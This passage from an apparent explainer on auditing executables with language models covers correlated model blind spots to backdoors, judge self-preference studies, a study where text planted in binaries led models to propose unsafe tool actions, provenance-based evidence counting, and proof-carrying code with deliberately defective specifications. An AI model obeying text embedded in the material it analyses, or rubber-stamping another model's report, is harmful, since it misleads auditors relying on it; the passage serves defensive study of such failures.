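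None of these studies tested executables, and the faults were mostly ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate ones. If two models have both learned to overlook a certain kind of backdoor, their errors on that kind could have a correlation close to 1, even if the correlation is low for everything else. An auditor who measured only the average correlation over ordinary bugs would miss this.

### When to vote and when to check

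How much an auditor gains from using several models also depends on how their answers are combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they usually chose the same wrong answer, so the vote could not pick out the right one.

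An auditor who can check each model's answer doesn't need a majority vote. If fourteen models find nothing and a fifteenth supplies an input that triggers a backdoor, the auditor can confirm the finding by running the program on that input. Extra models are therefore most useful when each finding comes with a witness, meaning evidence the auditor can test. Correlated errors are most harmful for judgments such as "this function looks harmless", where the auditor has only the vote to rely on.

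This is also a reason not to use a second model merely to approve the first model's report. A second model that sees the report may accept its reasoning, as Heumann's reviewing agent did with the workers' comments. It is better to have both models examine the executable separately and then compare their findings. The auditor can investigate the specific places where they disagree, but agreement doesn't show that the program is clean.

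### Do models favour work like their own?

A model might also be too lenient towards code that resembles its own. Most research on this uses models as judges that score answers or choose the better of two. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and some of it remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

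Later work has made the evidence for self-preference less clear. A judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or may choose almost at random because it is unsure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested the second explanation by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose the replacement about as often, the choice had little to do with who wrote the answer. In reproductions of four prominent studies, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

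*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' ratings with those of humans and six unrelated judges, and found self-preference for most pairs of related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, found that models shared a preference for model-written text but detected no extra preference for their own.

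A model's bias towards its own work therefore seems to vary between models, and is often smaller than early studies suggested. Choosing a reviewer from a different company may remove some of it, but not mistakes that the models share or any general preference for model-written text. These experiments also measured preferences between answers, and a model that prefers its own style may still report a missing length check when it sees one. In Song's experiment, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the code samples, all of which Claude had written.

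### Counting evidence by its origin

An executable can contain text that misleads a model reading it, so the auditor also has to control what the model can do and what counts as evidence. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested defences for both. The study is called RARE, after the problem of giving information from an executable an unjustified role.

A small conventional program decides whether the model may run each tool. The model must submit a structured request that lists the tool, its arguments, its purpose and the records the request relies on. The program checks the request against permissions that the analyst set in advance and that the model's output cannot change. It refuses requests to run unrestricted commands or to use network addresses taken from the executable.

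Santos-Grueiro tested this with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 specially written programs, which gave 40 cases. When the system labelled everything from the executable as data and kept it apart from the analyst's instructions, the models still proposed an unsafe action in 15 cases, compared with 35 without the labels. The outside check refused all 15 and allowed all 40 of the matching requests that came from the analyst.

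The other defence concerns whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an executable contains the name of a feature that the program doesn't have. Ghidra shows the text in its pseudo-C, and two other tools report it in their own formats. A model may then cite all three tools as evidence that the program has the feature, although their outputs come from the same few bytes.

To prevent this, the system keeps a record of where each piece of evidence came from, in a table that the model cannot edit. Before it accepts a claim, it groups the records by origin and counts each group once. The study compared this with ordinary counting on output from Ghidra, angr and r2pipe (an interface to Radare2), using 16 more programs and the same two models:

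| | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Each record counts separately | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Records grouped by origin | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Both methods received the same draft reports, so the difference comes from how they count, not from what the models wrote. In another part of the study, Santos-Grueiro removed the origin information and assigned each record its own origin. The grouping method then made the same decisions as ordinary counting on all 384 drafts.

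In 16 of the 32 false cases, the tools reported the same location in the executable. In the other 16, they reported different locations that traced back to a common source, and a rule that grouped only identical locations accepted all of them. The system therefore needs to record how each piece of evidence was derived as well as where it appeared.

Grouping did not make the reports fully reliable. On unaltered versions of the programs, both methods accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 cases. The models also repeated the false claims in the free-text part of their reports, which the system did not check. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having a conventional program write the final report from the checked claims alone. The test programs were small and artificial. Grouping can also only use connections that somebody has recorded, so two records with different recorded origins may still depend on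 each other.

Two models also share one source if both read Ghidra's pseudo-C, so Ghidra's mistaken test for a value below −128 could mislead both. An auditor would do better to give one model Ghidra's output and the other a different decompiler's, or to have one model run the executable. A model and a conventional analysis tool may not be independent either, since *Trusting the Tool* reports that model auditors defer to static-analysis results. If a model has already seen the tool's warning, its agreement adds little.

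### Code that arrives with a proof

A supplier can also help the auditor by sending evidence with the program. Tests are the usual choice, but they are weak evidence when the model that wrote the code also wrote them. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, had two models write programs along with tests for them. In groups of 80 to 107 programs that passed their own tests, 4 to 9 failed a larger, independent set of tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites 2025 research in which model-written tests reflected the error patterns of the model that wrote them.

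A proof can show that a program obeys a rule on every input. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a rule chosen by the recipient. The recipient's software works out from the machine code what must be true for the program to obey the rule, and a small checker then confirms that the proof establishes it. If somebody changes the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still holds for the new version. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, the compiler or whatever wrote the proof.

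The payments function shows how this works. Suppose the rule is that the function may read only from the list of payments. It reads memory in one place, the instruction `mov ecx, [rdi]` at position d, so the supplier provides a statement that should be true whenever the processor reaches that instruction:

```
rdi = start + 4k   for some whole number k, where 0 ≤ k < count
```

The checker must confirm that k is less than `count` every time the processor reaches position d. This is true the first time because k is 0 and the function has already returned if the list was empty. It remains true because each pass adds 4 to `rdi`, which raises k by one, and the code jumps back only if `rdi` has not reached the end of the list. Every read is therefore inside the list, however long the list is. Checking such a statement is routine, although finding one can be difficult in a large program.

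Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model can write the proofs even if it sometimes writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject the invalid ones. The auditor still has to trust the checker, which can have bugs too. A presentation from the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, points out that disagreements between independently written checkers expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Comparing two checkers is more useful than comparing two language models, because the checkers are supposed to give exactly the same answer.

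### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took so much expert work that few suppliers could have provided them. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and some code needed a fix before a proof was possible.

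The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed many generated inputs to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 such programs exits normally on all inputs under 64 MB, not just those tried in testing, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

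This is strong evidence against one large class of mistakes. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they don't depend on a decompiler or on the compiler being correct, though they do depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. A customer who runs the library on an Intel processor has a different executable, which would need its own proof. The proofs also don't cover functions that the test programs never call.

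More importantly for an auditor, a program that never crashes can still contain a backdoor. The code planted in BinaryAudit's web server runs commands from a hidden header, and it could do so without crashing or misusing memory. The same is true of the condition in the payments function. Its extra instructions never change `rdi`, so the proof above would still be valid even though the function would leave out the payment of 4,111,307.

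### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the statement of what the program should do. In September 2026, Zhai, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this limit in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, using 12 small Python tasks. For each task, they prepared a sound package of program, specification and proof, and a second package with a deliberate defect. The proof checker accepted all 24 packages.

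There were four kinds of defect, with three examples of each. The right-hand column shows what each kind would look like in the payments function with its planted condition.

| Defect | How the altered payments function could pass |
|---|---|
| The specification asks for too little | It requires only that the result is never above the correct total |
| An added rule assumes the answer | The rule states that the function returns the correct total, without deriving this from the code |
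| The proof is about a different program | It covers a version without the planted condition |
| The rules of the language are wrong | They treat any comparison with 4,111,307 as false |

The checker worked correctly in every case, because each conclusion followed from the rules and assumptions it received. The problem was the rules and assumptions themselves.

Zhai and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to audit the packages. It identified 10 of the 12 defects, and it found the other two when the researchers repeated attempts that had failed because the service was overloaded. It also accepted all 12 sound packages. This suggests that a model can help to review specifications too, but the instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, and with only 12 defects the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. A person needed only about five minutes to review each pair, so an auditor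 could review programs this small by hand.

Similar defects arise without any intention to deceive. One specification in the project, meant to describe how Python splits text into words, covered only 4 of the 29 characters Python treats as spaces. In another part of the study, agents wrote specifications for programs in a language whose operators had unfamiliar meanings. Without extra guidance, 31 of 124 attempts left out inputs the specification had to cover. Some restricted the input so that the program's loop never ran, which makes the proof much easier but almost worthless.

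Auditors should write the specification themselves, or at least read every line of it, including the assumptions about the input. A supplier could hide a planted condition behind an innocent-looking assumption, such as that no payment exceeds 4,000,000. Auditors also have to confirm that the proof applies to the executable they received. Proof-carrying code does this automatically by starting from the machine code.

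For the payments function, the complete specification fits on one line:

```
result = the sum of payments[i] over every i where payments[i] > limit
```

This assumes that `count` gives the length of the list and that no sum is too large for 32 bits. A supplier whose function contained the planted condition could not prove that the function meets the specification, so an auditor with a valid proof would not have to look for the condition. Few real programs have a specification that short. A web server's specification would have to define who may run commands, which files each request may read and what the server may send elsewhere, and a backdoor could still use anything the specification did not forbid.
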